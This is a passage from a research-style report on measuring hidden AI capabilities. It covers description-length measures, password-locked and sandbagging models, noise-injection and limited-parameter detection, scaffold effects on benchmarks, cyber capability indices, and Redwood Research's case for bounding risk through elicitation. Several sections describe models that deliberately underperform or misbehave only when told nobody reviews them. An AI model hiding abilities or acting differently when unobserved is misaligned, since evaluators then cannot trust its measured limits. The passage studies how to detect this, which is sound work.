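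If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, recording that answer with the model's help takes −log₂ p bits. An answer with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, one with a probability of one eighth takes 3 bits, and a certain answer takes 0 bits.

1. Before the model trains on an example, note how many bits the correct answer costs. Then train on that example and move on to the next.
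2. Add up these costs over the whole training set.
3. When training is finished, measure the average cost per answer on new examples of the same kind, and multiply it by the number of training examples.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 2.

If ℓᵢ is the cost of answer i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples and L_test is the finished model's average cost on new ones, then

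EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L_test.

Suppose four training answers take 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 bits to encode, for a total of 6.5 bits. The probability the model gives the right answer has then risen from 12.5% to about 71%. If the finished model needs 0.4 bits for each new answer, four of them would take 1.6 bits, so the EDL is 6.5 − 1.6 = 4.9 bits.

Donoway and colleagues explain the subtraction with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the untrained model. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends him the answers one at a time, and both train on each answer as it arrives, so they end up with identical trained models. The sum in step 2 is the length of Alice's message. EDL is the part of that message that will help Bob with future questions.

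Step 3 uses new examples so that memorization doesn't count toward the EDL. If the answers are coin flips, each takes about 1 bit to encode both during training and afterwards, so the EDL is close to zero however long the training lasts.

To tell eliciting from teaching, a tester measures the EDL per example with training sets of different sizes. In this invented case, both models start at 3 bits per answer, so testing them before training would show no difference.

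| Examples trained on | Hidden ability: bits per new answer | Hidden ability: EDL per example | Missing ability: bits per new answer | Missing ability: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | – | 3.0 | – |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.93 | 2.2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The EDL per example falls from the start for the model with the hidden ability and rises for the other. Donoway and colleagues associate the falling pattern with eliciting and the rising one with teaching, though real teaching usually takes far more than four examples. The model with the hidden ability absorbed 2.8 bits in total and finished learning, while the other absorbed 6 bits and still had more to learn.

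One example can be enough for elicitation because it shows the model which of its abilities to use. "What is 2 + 2?" has several acceptable answers, including "4", "2 × 2" and "a simple addition problem", and one example shows which kind the user wants. Teaching is slower at first when a task has many parts. If a task involves 50 concepts and each example covers one at random, a model needs about 225 examples on average to see every concept at least once. Until it has seen most of them, each further example adds more than the one before.

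Donoway and colleagues report both patterns in Llama 3 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In their most persuasive experiment, they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication, then measured a task that depended on that skill. The pattern switched from teaching to elicitation, and the amount of information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, which applies EDL to more kinds of task, including reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning, finds that a single example can sometimes bring out a large fraction of a model's best performance.

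This is good evidence that the distinction is real and that testers can measure it in small models. Measuring it in a company's best model would be harder. Donoway and colleagues developed EDL for training on examples and write that extending it to reinforcement learning would need further work. This is a large omission because reinforcement learning is now a main stage of training. Prompts and scaffolds don't change the weights, so they have no EDL.

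The choice of training method and test data also affects the result. A higher learning rate can change the EDL of the same model on the same examples. A model that has to learn to write "The answer is 12" instead of "12" will pick up the format quickly, which can look like elicitation, so Donoway and colleagues advise scoring only the answer itself. A narrow ability can also be missed by a broad test, because a rule that saves 1 bit on 2% of the questions adds only 0.02 bits per question on average. A developer worried about one step in making a weapon would need a dataset about that step.

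An older measure, effective data transferred, is the amount of fine-tuning data that pre-training replaces. Suppose a pre-trained model reaches a certain performance after 1,000 examples, and an untrained model of the same size would need 50,000. Pre-training then replaced 49,000 examples. When that number is very large compared with the 1,000, most of the ability came from pre-training, and fine-tuning did little more than elicit it. But the comparison requires training a model from scratch on the task data, and for a task such as a multi-step cyber attack, that model might never succeed.

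### Counting the parameters

An earlier paper by Donoway, Joren and others, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), limits how much of the model can change. The researchers trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters and compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. If S₀ is the score before fine-tuning, S_full the score after full fine-tuning and S_k the score after training only k parameters, the share of the performance gap recovered is

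share(k) = (S_k − S₀) / (S_full − S₀).

They found that 10 to 100 parameters could recover up to half the gap, and that thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. For a model that scores 20% before fine-tuning and 80% after, that means scores of up to 50% and 77%. As k increased, the share recovered followed an S-shaped curve across tasks, model sizes and model families, including reasoning models.

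In a model with 8 billion parameters, 10,000 parameters are one in every 800,000. At 16 bits each, they can store at most 20 kilobytes, or roughly ten pages of plain text. It's hard to see how a broad skill could fit in that space, so most of the skill must have been in the model already.

The number of parameters trained doesn't measure how much compute an attacker would need, though. Training 100 parameters still means running the whole model on every example, and anyone who has the weights can train all the parameters. The count is better read as a sign of how much was missing from the model.

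Ward, Riechers and Shai found something similar for reasoning training, which Epoch AI estimated to improve a model about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. They trained the simplest possible adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it recovered 73 to 90% of the reasoning-benchmark performance of full fine-tuning. If those percentages are shares of the whole score rather than of the gap, they are higher than the formula above would give. For example, a model that starts at 50% and reaches 68% with the adapter and 80% with full fine-tuning has 85% of the performance but has recovered only 60% of the gap. Even so, the result suggests that much of what looked like a tenfold improvement was already within the model's reach.

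### Models built to hide an ability

An ordinary model's true ability is unknown, so nobody can check whether a method has brought all of it out. Researchers can get around this by building a model with a hidden ability whose size they know.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. On programming tasks, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. The score with the password is the known ceiling, which they then tried to reach without the password.

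| Method | Task | Hidden performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on high-quality answers | Programming and mathematics | Nearly all, often most of it from a single example |
| Fine-tuning on high-quality answers | Multiple-choice questions | Most, after a few hundred examples |
| Fine-tuning on high-quality answers | Explaining errors in code | Part, with a large gap remaining |
| Fine-tuning on answers from a weaker model | All of these | Part, often far below the ceiling however many examples |
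| Reinforcement learning, starting from poor answers | Tasks where a grader can recognize good answers | The majority, if the starting answers are good enough |

Except on multiple-choice questions, 512 examples worked little better than 4. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice examples are less informative and easier to memorize. This is consistent with EDL, in which the answer to a four-option question can supply at most 2 bits. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also unlocked the ability to solve other kinds, including some that the researchers had locked with different passwords.

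The results with the weaker model's answers matter most for dangerous abilities. A tester without a virology expert can write only mediocre demonstrations, and in these experiments more of them did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people demonstrating the task. An attacker without expertise faces the same problem, so for some abilities a lack of good examples may be a bigger barrier than the cost of computing.

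A password lock may be easier to undo than whatever makes an ordinary model underperform, because the researchers added the lock by fine-tuning. They partly addressed this by training some models with the lock from the start, and the results were broadly similar. The experiments also start with an ability the model certainly has. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this kind of fine-tuning can't estimate the gains from tools, scaffolds or very large fine-tuning runs.

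The number of examples needed also depends on the method. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports a technique that changes selected parts of a model's internals. On a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, it did better with four demonstrations than full fine-tuning with sixteen. So an ability that takes hundreds of examples to bring out today may take only a few next year, even though the model hasn't changed.

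Another method needs no examples. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* describes adding random noise to a model's weights. Ordinary models get steadily worse as the noise increases, but models with a hidden ability can improve, probably because the noise disrupts whatever suppresses the ability while leaving some of it intact. An improvement can therefore alert a tester to a hidden ability, but the improved score is a poor estimate of its size because the noise damages the ability too.

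Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, apply the idea of training few parameters to behaviours, meaning things a model can do but seldom does. They train a random fraction p of a model's parameters (or of an adapter's) on examples of a behaviour, usually for 100 steps, and then divide the score by the score of a version with all of those parameters trained:

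R(p) = score with fraction p trained / score with everything trained.

They then run the same procedure on a model or behaviour they believe has nothing hidden. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, sometimes pretends to have run code it can't run. An earlier large search had found prompts that trigger this, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter trained, R was 0.64 for pretending to have run code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

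Kane and colleagues also built five models that misbehave only when told that nobody reviews their answers. Ten prompting attacks, each with 100 responses per model, didn't distinguish these models from harmless ones, but training a small fraction of the parameters did. If the fraction is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears. For most of the behaviours, training 3 to 10% of the parameters worked best.

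R has no fixed meaning without a comparison. In one experiment, Google's Gemma3-27b-it needed 15 to 25% of the adapter's parameters to express as much distress as it did after full training. In another, on the same kind of examples, 5% was enough. Both times, Gemma needed fewer parameters than the controls to learn the behaviour. The method can also miss a behaviour that a model has already learned. One of the five built models had learned to leave tasks unfinished, but with 5% of its parameters trained, it struggled to learn that behaviour just as the other four did. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method produces false positives or misses real problems, and they note that it works only for behaviours an auditor already has examples of.

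### Easy to reach, but how high?

Each of these measures describes how accessible a capability is, but a safety threshold concerns how far performance can rise. A more accessible capability may still reach a lower score. For example, suppose the safety threshold is a score of 60%. One model goes from 10% to 40% after five examples and then stops improving. Another needs 50,000 examples and reaches 90%. The first model's capability is more accessible, but only the second model crosses the threshold, and a well-funded group could train it that far.

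The share of the gap recovered has the same limitation, because it treats full fine-tuning as the ceiling. If full fine-tuning raises one model from 20% to 24% and another from 20% to 80%, training 10,000 parameters can recover 95% of the gap in both. If the training data is poor, even full fine-tuning will leave a model well below what it could do, as happened with the weaker model's answers in the password experiments.

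A small EDL is also ambiguous. OpenAI's hacking training barely improved gpt-oss-120b, for example. If the model absorbed few bits, it may already have been showing nearly all it could do, or the training may have failed to teach it anything. The first explanation would reassure a developer, but EDL alone can't rule out the second.

Even the line between eliciting and teaching depends on how many attempts a user can afford. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

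1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 60%. The gain is 59 points with one attempt, which looks like a new ability, but about 8 points with 256 attempts, because the model could usually solve the problem within that many attempts before the training. If the original success rate had been one in a million, 256 attempts would almost never have produced a success, and for practical purposes the training would have created the ability.

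This is why researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning does. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) describes a growing consensus that it usually makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. The paper reports an exception, a training recipe that improved results on the 2025 and 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, even when the model had many attempts at each question. The researchers call this an expansion of capability, but they also describe it as surfacing dormant abilities. They have not explained why the 2024 edition gave a different result, though they suspect that some of its questions had leaked into training data.

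Donoway and colleagues leave open whether the early course of EDL could predict the ceiling. Related evidence from very small models is discouraging. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) studies language models that lost abilities when researchers removed some of their layers. The researchers fitted curves to short training pilots to predict how far each ability would recover. For mathematics, the curves predicted ceilings of 0.10 and 0.04 for two models, but longer training took them to 0.29 and 0.34. For a third model, the curve predicted full recovery, but the result was 0.58. The paper concludes that short pilots cannot distinguish a capability that is recovering slowly from one that will not recover further.

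Each pilot ran only once and used 60 test questions per ability, so some of the error is probably noise. Khatri and colleagues predicted a reinforcement learning run much more accurately, but they needed data from the first half of that run. A safety team would want a forecast that takes far less compute than the training it predicts, but a short pilot is most likely to miss abilities that are slow to appear.

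## Do gains from different methods and in different domains combine into one number?

Most measurements so far cover one enhancement at a time, but a determined attacker would fine-tune a model, put it in a good scaffold and pay for a large token budget all at once. One figure for the total gain makes sense only if methods rank in roughly the same order on different tasks. Otherwise the figure depends on which tasks the tester picked. The gain from two methods together must also be predictable from the gain from each alone, because nobody can test every combination when ten optional methods already allow 1,024.

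The simplest prediction is that gains in points add up. If S₀ is the plain score, S_A and S_B are the scores with one method each, and S_AB is the score with both, then

interaction = S_AB − S_A − S_B + S₀.

If one method adds 5 points and another adds 10, their interaction is zero when the two together add 15 points and −4 when they add only 11. For compute-equivalent gains, zero interaction means that the two factors multiply.

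### One addition, four tests

The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues includes Minerva, which Google made by fine-tuning its PaLM model on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers, cleaned in a way that kept the equations. Google also tried majority voting, in which the model answers each question many times and submits its most common answer. The table gives the estimated CEG on four tests.

| Test | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and majority voting | Factor that voting adds |
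|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (school word problems) | 5 | 6 | 1.2 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science and mathematics) | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| OCWCourses (university problems) | 67 | 2,400 | 36 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | about 700 |

Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and attribute this to the straight line they fitted. But the gains differ between tests even without the fitted line. On MATH and OCWCourses, an 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat a 540-billion-parameter PaLM, so fine-tuning was worth more than a 67-fold increase in model size. On the other two tests, a 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored slightly below the same PaLM, so fine-tuning was worth less than a 9-fold increase.

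If a test score rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, the points gained are proportional to the logarithm of the CEG, so the factors in the table exaggerate what majority voting added. For MATH, ln(1,200,000)/ln(1,700) is about 1.9, so adding voting to fine-tuning increased the points gained by about 90%. For GSM8k, the increase was about 10%. This difference is large, but much smaller than the table's factors of 700 and 1.2 suggest. Part of it may come from effort, since voting multiplied inference compute by more than 64 on the two harder tests and by more than 16 on the easier two.

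The gains from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, vary more widely. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning to train it to give answers that people preferred. The CEG was above 3,900 when human judges compared answers, and above 130 on three language benchmarks, one for truthfulness and two for summarizing, where a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On many other language benchmarks there was little or no gain.

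The largest figure comes from the measure OpenAI trained the model to do well on, which Davidson and colleagues consider too optimistic. It is the product of a factor of more than 30 from demonstrations and a further factor of more than 130 from reinforcement learning, or more than 3,900 in total. Multiplying them assumes that the first gain would hold in far larger models. A plain GPT-3 with 3,900 times the compute of the smallest InstructGPT would have about 5 trillion parameters, and the comparison included no model that large.

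### Whether gains add up

Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined gains usually fall well short of the product of the separate gains, but few studies had measured methods both separately and together. AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions, shows why testing methods in sequence isn't enough. Its developers added six techniques to a 1-billion-parameter model in one of 720 possible orders, and the share of problems solved went from 6.7% to 6.6, 7.7, 6.8, 10.6, 12.4 and 12.2%. The last technique, which groups candidate programs by how they behave and submits one from each group, seems to have lowered the share by 0.2 points, but it might have helped if it had been added first.

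Newer experiments test methods separately and together. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, ran four fine-tuned open models and the two base models behind them in four scaffolds, on the programming problems of SWE-bench Verified. Subtracting each base model's score gives the gain from fine-tuning, in points. (The fine-tuned models' scores in OpenHands are published results rather than new runs.)

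| Fine-tuned model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego | 23.6 | 21.0 | −10.0 | 29.6 |
| SERA | 25.2 | 10.2 | 17.4 | 18.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 21.5 | 27.6 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| Nebius | 24.5 | 19.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 |

The four rounds of fine-tuning produce similar gains in OpenHands, the scaffold that supplied most of the open training data for such agents. In the other three scaffolds, the gains differ widely, and a different model gains most in each. A tester who used only OpenHands would therefore conclude that the four rounds were about equally good.

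Adding the gains together would have badly underpredicted SWE-Lego's score. Its base model scored 18.4% in OpenCode. Moving to OpenHands added 10.6 points, and fine-tuning within OpenCode subtracted 10, so the prediction for both changes is 19%. The actual score was 52.6%, an interaction of nearly 34 points. Much of this gap arose because OpenCode could not read the format in which SWE-Lego wrote its tool calls, so most runs there contained no usable action. An attacker would probably notice and fix that. The other gaps are harder to explain. Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that models learn planning habits specific to the scaffold they trained in, but asking two of the models to write a plan first added only about 2 points.

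The type of fine-tuning seems to matter too. *CoTrace* (2026) reports that a model in mini-SWE-agent solved 34.7% of a smaller set of SWE-bench problems before training, 24.7% after training on examples and 36.7% after reinforcement learning. The version trained on examples solved 35.0% in the scaffold its developers had adapted to it. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that in one unfamiliar scaffold, a 30-billion-parameter model trained on examples produced a valid entry only 17.7% of the time, against 83.9% for a version trained in synthetic practice environments. These are only two papers, but both suggest that a model trained on examples also learns the conventions of the scaffold that produced them.

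### Whether scaffolds keep their order

Most comparisons of scaffolds run each pairing of model and scaffold only once, so a scaffold's effect can't be distinguished from chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, an identical rerun typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching the scaffold also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%. No scaffold was consistently best, and their average scores across the seven models differed by at most 1.5 points.

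Some pairings of model and scaffold were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on 445 other tasks. The likely cause is that OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when a response hits the length limit, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set.

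The effect of reasoning also depended on the scaffold. When Liu and Han turned reasoning off for another Qwen model, its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose by 2 to 3 points in the other two scaffolds. This is weak evidence, because a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time.

The same change of scaffold can help some models much more than others. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) published his predictions before collecting data, then ran five models in three scaffolds on general-assistant questions that need web searches and files. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in a simple ReAct loop and 84% in a scaffold that used separate copies of the model to plan, act and rate. The second scaffold helped all three Claude models by 19 to 28 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 6 points and GPT-5.5 only 2, and neither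 gain was distinguishable from zero.

These figures for Claude leave out runs that hit a software error. The simple loop also had a different web tool, so the comparison doesn't isolate scaffold design. Starace ran every model with reasoning off, which may have made the separate planning step more valuable than usual. METR's preliminary results show the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 appears to do better in the simple ReAct loop and GPT-5 in Triframe, which also divides the work among copies of the model.

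Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how far different scaffolds agree on the order of models. With a very large number of tasks, their measure is

agreement = V_model / (V_model + V_pairing).

V_model is the variance in performance due to differences between models that persist across scaffolds, and V_pairing is the variance due to particular models suiting particular scaffolds. If V_model is 3 and V_pairing is 1, agreement is 0.75. Across nine benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing test to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. These estimates are rough. Most of the benchmarks had only two scaffolds, and the lowest estimate has a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.58. The high agreement on CORE-Bench Hard also may not hold for a new model. GPT-5.4's score on the corrected version of that test varied by 44 points depending on the scaffold.

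Adding tasks would not fix this. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many similar tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most 0.10, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from testing so few scaffolds.

Two scaffolds can also produce the same total score while solving different tasks. Nadgir and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82% on the corrected CORE-Bench in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, yet the two scaffolds gave different outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks. The difference between the two scores is zero, but if someone could pick the best of three scaffolds for each task, the model would solve all 39, about ten points more than in the best single scaffold. Some of that gain would come from having three attempts, but an attacker could also make three attempts.

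### Do scaffold gains fade as models improve?

Developers now train their models to work as agents, which could make older scaffold techniques redundant. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects published scores on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged from 73.2% to 77.6%. The second range mixes two models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

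Liu and Han provide better evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks in every scaffold and every run. With Claude Opus 5, they also removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, then removed its command line, and then replaced the program with a release from a year earlier. None of these changes moved the score by more than one task.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but this held only on the easier questions. There, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks. Better models varied less between scaffolds on one measure of success (a correlation of −0.73), but not on the share of tasks that earned full credit (+0.16).

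A scaffold may help by making up for a model's limitations, and harder tasks may keep revealing new ones. If so, a gain can also carry over to other models that share the same limitation. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a coding agent a working memory of only 20,480 tokens, then changed the scaffold to shorten old tool results and to respond when the agent got stuck. The agent went from solving 43 of 169 tasks to solving 72, and the same scaffold helped three other models without any adjustment. Because harder tasks can reveal gains that easier ones hide, testers should measure a scaffold's effect on tasks that the new model still fails.

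### One trigger or several

There is still a good practical case for a single number. A policy has to specify when a developer must act, and using several separate triggers makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Abilities also tend to rise together. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the reliability of a model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. The resulting ranking agreed with four outside benchmarks better than a ranking by average score did, although they warn that this doesn't prove a single underlying ability exists. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* found that rankings stayed roughly stable across eight benchmarks when a new scaffold was introduced, and suggests that scaffolds tuned to one company's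 models may be too few to change the overall ranking.

One result supports adding gains together. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) modelled scores on the SWE-bench leaderboard as a model effect plus a scaffold effect, with no interaction, and accounted for 98.9% of the variation. But the fit uses 16 adjustable numbers to reproduce 20 scores. The same fit to random scores would account for about 79% of the variation on average, and the usual correction for this lowers the 98.9% to about 95%. That is still high, but there are only four more scores than adjustable numbers, and submitters choose which pairings of model and scaffold appear on the leaderboard.

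The case for separate numbers starts from what an attack requires. Breaking into a system takes at least two skills, finding a weakness and building a way to exploit it. If the steps succeed independently, then

chance of success = chance of finding × chance of exploiting.

A hypothetical model that finds vulnerabilities 95% of the time and exploits the ones it finds 5% of the time would average 50% on the two skills. But an attack requires both, so its attacks would succeed only 4.75% of the time. Fine-tuning that raised its exploitation rate to 50% would make attacks succeed 47.5% of the time, ten times as often. In a plain average of 40 benchmarks, the same 45-point gain on one benchmark would add about one point.

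Correlation between abilities offers little protection here, because it describes released models, which companies train to be good at many things. Someone who fine-tunes a model for one purpose is trying to raise one ability separately from the others. Davidson and colleagues point out that most narrow techniques have equivalents in other domains. For example, the method that trained a verifier to check mathematics could train one to check instructions for biological experiments.

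I take neither side's evidence to exclude the other's conclusion, since the two numbers would do different jobs.

A general index is a reasonable way to decide when a model needs another full round of tests. It is a poor basis for declaring the model safe, because a large rise in one dangerous skill may barely change the index.

### An index for one kind of danger

A compromise is to combine benchmarks only within one dangerous field. Epoch AI did this for cybersecurity in June 2026, adapting the method of its general index to about fifteen benchmarks. It estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

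Combining the benchmarks helped settle a dispute over whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equally good at hacking, as some observers had argued. Epoch AI traced that view partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which did score close to GPT-5.5, and partly to benchmarks that were nearly saturated. Newer and harder benchmarks in the index showed the gap between the two models.

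Even within one field, the index combines benchmarks with different rules. Most count a single attempt, but one of OpenAI's allows 12 and another allows 16. For AISI's simulated networks, almost all the runs Epoch AI used had 100 million tokens. Epoch AI also treated 65% as the highest possible score on one benchmark, because its creators estimated that only 60 to 70% of the weaknesses in it allow the required attack. These rules matter less when comparing models on the same benchmark, but they mean that the index doesn't hold elicitation constant across benchmarks.

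The more serious gap is that the index's benchmarks mostly measure building exploits. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding weaknesses in source code, so it had to rely on indirect evidence. At 21 organizations, the number of serious weaknesses on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic had given selected companies access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for the search, so the rise may reflect spending as much as skill. In curl, heavily checked software that other AI tools had already scanned, the model found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. If a future model became much better at finding weaknesses but no better at exploiting them, its attacks would succeed more often, but its score on this index would hardly change.

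## Can a measured gain limit what others will get out of the model later?

Every score, including one on an index for a single danger, shows only what a model did for one group of testers. If they got 60%, the model can do at least that well, and someone with a better method may get more. A developer deciding whether to release the model needs a figure it will stay below.

If S*(T) is the highest score that anyone could get from model M by date T, then a test under setup A before that date gives

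S(M, A) ≤ S*(T),

while the developer needs to show that S*(T) is below the danger threshold.

Repeating the test doesn't solve this. If a model fails a task in all 100 attempts, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate in that setup is below about 3%, but can't assume the same limit for a new scaffold.

A model's failures on easier tasks can support an upper limit on what it can do. If it can't finish a two-day research task, even with every advantage its testers can think of, it probably can't run a project lasting several weeks. This reasoning only works if there are tasks the model fails, and testers are running out of them. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR reported that it was "not able to upper-bound" the model's capabilities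 this way. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects spanning several weeks, but that judgement also relied on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

By September, METR's own tests had become a supplement to other evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on scores from Anthropic on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff, and background on earlier models. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) thought full automation of AI research was unlikely but said it was uncertain.

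### Standing in for an attacker, and for the model

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research nonprofit Redwood Research, examines what it would take for test results to set an upper limit. It divides a capability evaluation into four steps.

1. Choose a measure of risk, such as the number of hidden security flaws a model plants in a company's code each month.
2. Build a proxy task that resembles the dangerous task or contains easier parts of it.
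3. Elicit the best performance on the proxy that the model might reach in real use.
4. Estimate from that result an upper limit on the original measure of risk.

An error in any step can make the limit too low. If the testers' elicitation in step 3 was weak, careful statistics in step 4 will give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Redwood Research also distinguishes two purposes of elicitation, which use the same techniques. In human-bounding elicitation, testers try to get as much out of the model as people who might misuse it could. In generalization-bounding elicitation, the developer builds a version of the model meant to be at least as dangerous as the real one might turn out to be, because something in real use might bring out abilities that the model did not show in the test.

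For human attackers, the argument depends on comparing labour and skill. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably outnumbers all the lone terrorists who might try to use a model and has more skill per person. The team can't match everyone who works on open-source AI, but it can keep up with the terrorists by reading the same published research. The argument is sound for lone attackers but much weaker for a government or a large criminal group, which could employ more than 100 people and keep its methods secret.

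### What the developer has to show about the model

Standing in for the model takes a longer argument, and the argument depends on the method.

One option is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to carry out every request without refusing. The developer first needs a full list of reasons the model might do worse in the test than in use. Redwood Research lists deliberate underperformance, a lingering aversion to harmful tasks, and a habit of imitating people. A model that imitates people may miss a better approach of its own.

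The developer must then argue that helpful-only training removed most of these causes. That is plausible for an aversion to harm, which would also appear in training if the training included some dangerous requests. It is less plausible for a problem confined to a few tasks that never came up in training.

A measured gain can limit what others will get out of the model later only if any remaining reasons it could be too low are unlikely. A developer can check that performance rises smoothly from one model to the next, or that the model does better on easy problems than on hard ones, but these checks help little with an ability that nobody knows how to predict. The post expresses doubt that models of the time were capable of targeted underperformance, but that argument will stop holding as models improve.

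The other option is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. The developer must then show that any underperformance in the test would also occur during training, and that training would remove it.

The first of these claims can fail by chance when there are few tasks. In an example from Redwood Research, a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task ends up in the test set and is never trained on. If it underperforms on three, the chance that all three end up in the test set is one in twelve. Training on a small task set is therefore more likely to miss underperformance confined to a few tasks than underperformance across many.

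The second claim requires that training reward better performance, and training on human demonstrations may not do that. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents check their score about eight times as often as human experts do. An agent fine-tuned to work like the experts might give up a habit that suits it and score lower than before. Similarly, in the password experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, training on demonstrations from a weaker model often left much of the hidden ability unused. Redwood Research adds that people can spend a week demonstrating or grading what an agent produces in five minutes, so the problem may become serious only when models are far better than people at the task. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it works only if graders can recognize good work and the model tries its best strategy often enough to be rewarded for it.

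Even a good training signal may not be enough to elicit an ability. Expert demonstrations are expensive, so a developer may have only a handful. If the model underperforms only rarely, correcting it barely changes the average training result. Some abilities may also come from generalization rather than direct training. For example, a model trained on tasks lasting days might generalize to learning on the job over a month, and a developer who can't train that ability directly may not be able to elicit it through training either.

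Underperformance may be a simple habit, like refusing, that a few examples can remove. Experiments with models built to underperform are the best way to check, but Redwood Research points out that such experiments measure recovery only up to a level that researchers have already seen the model reach.

### Why retesting needs secure weights

The model and the methods people use with it change over time, but all of this assumes that they stay fixed. Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably can't build a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community. It proposes treating the changing situation as a series of short periods with fixed conditions. The developer estimates an upper limit for present conditions, then tests again as scaffolds and training methods improve.

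This works "so long as AI software remains secure on developer servers". The limit then only has to hold until the developer has run the next test and reacted to the result. If a new scaffold makes the model dangerous, the developer can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. Retesting can still miss a scaffold that an attacker never publishes, so the developer also has to watch how people use the model.

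Once the weights are public or stolen, the developer can't take the copies back, even if a later test shows that the model has become dangerous. The first assessment therefore has to cover every method that people will invent while anyone still finds the model worth using. When OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to estimate its worst case before release, it could use only methods available in August 2025, but people who have the weights can also apply anything published since.

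### Models that recognize a test

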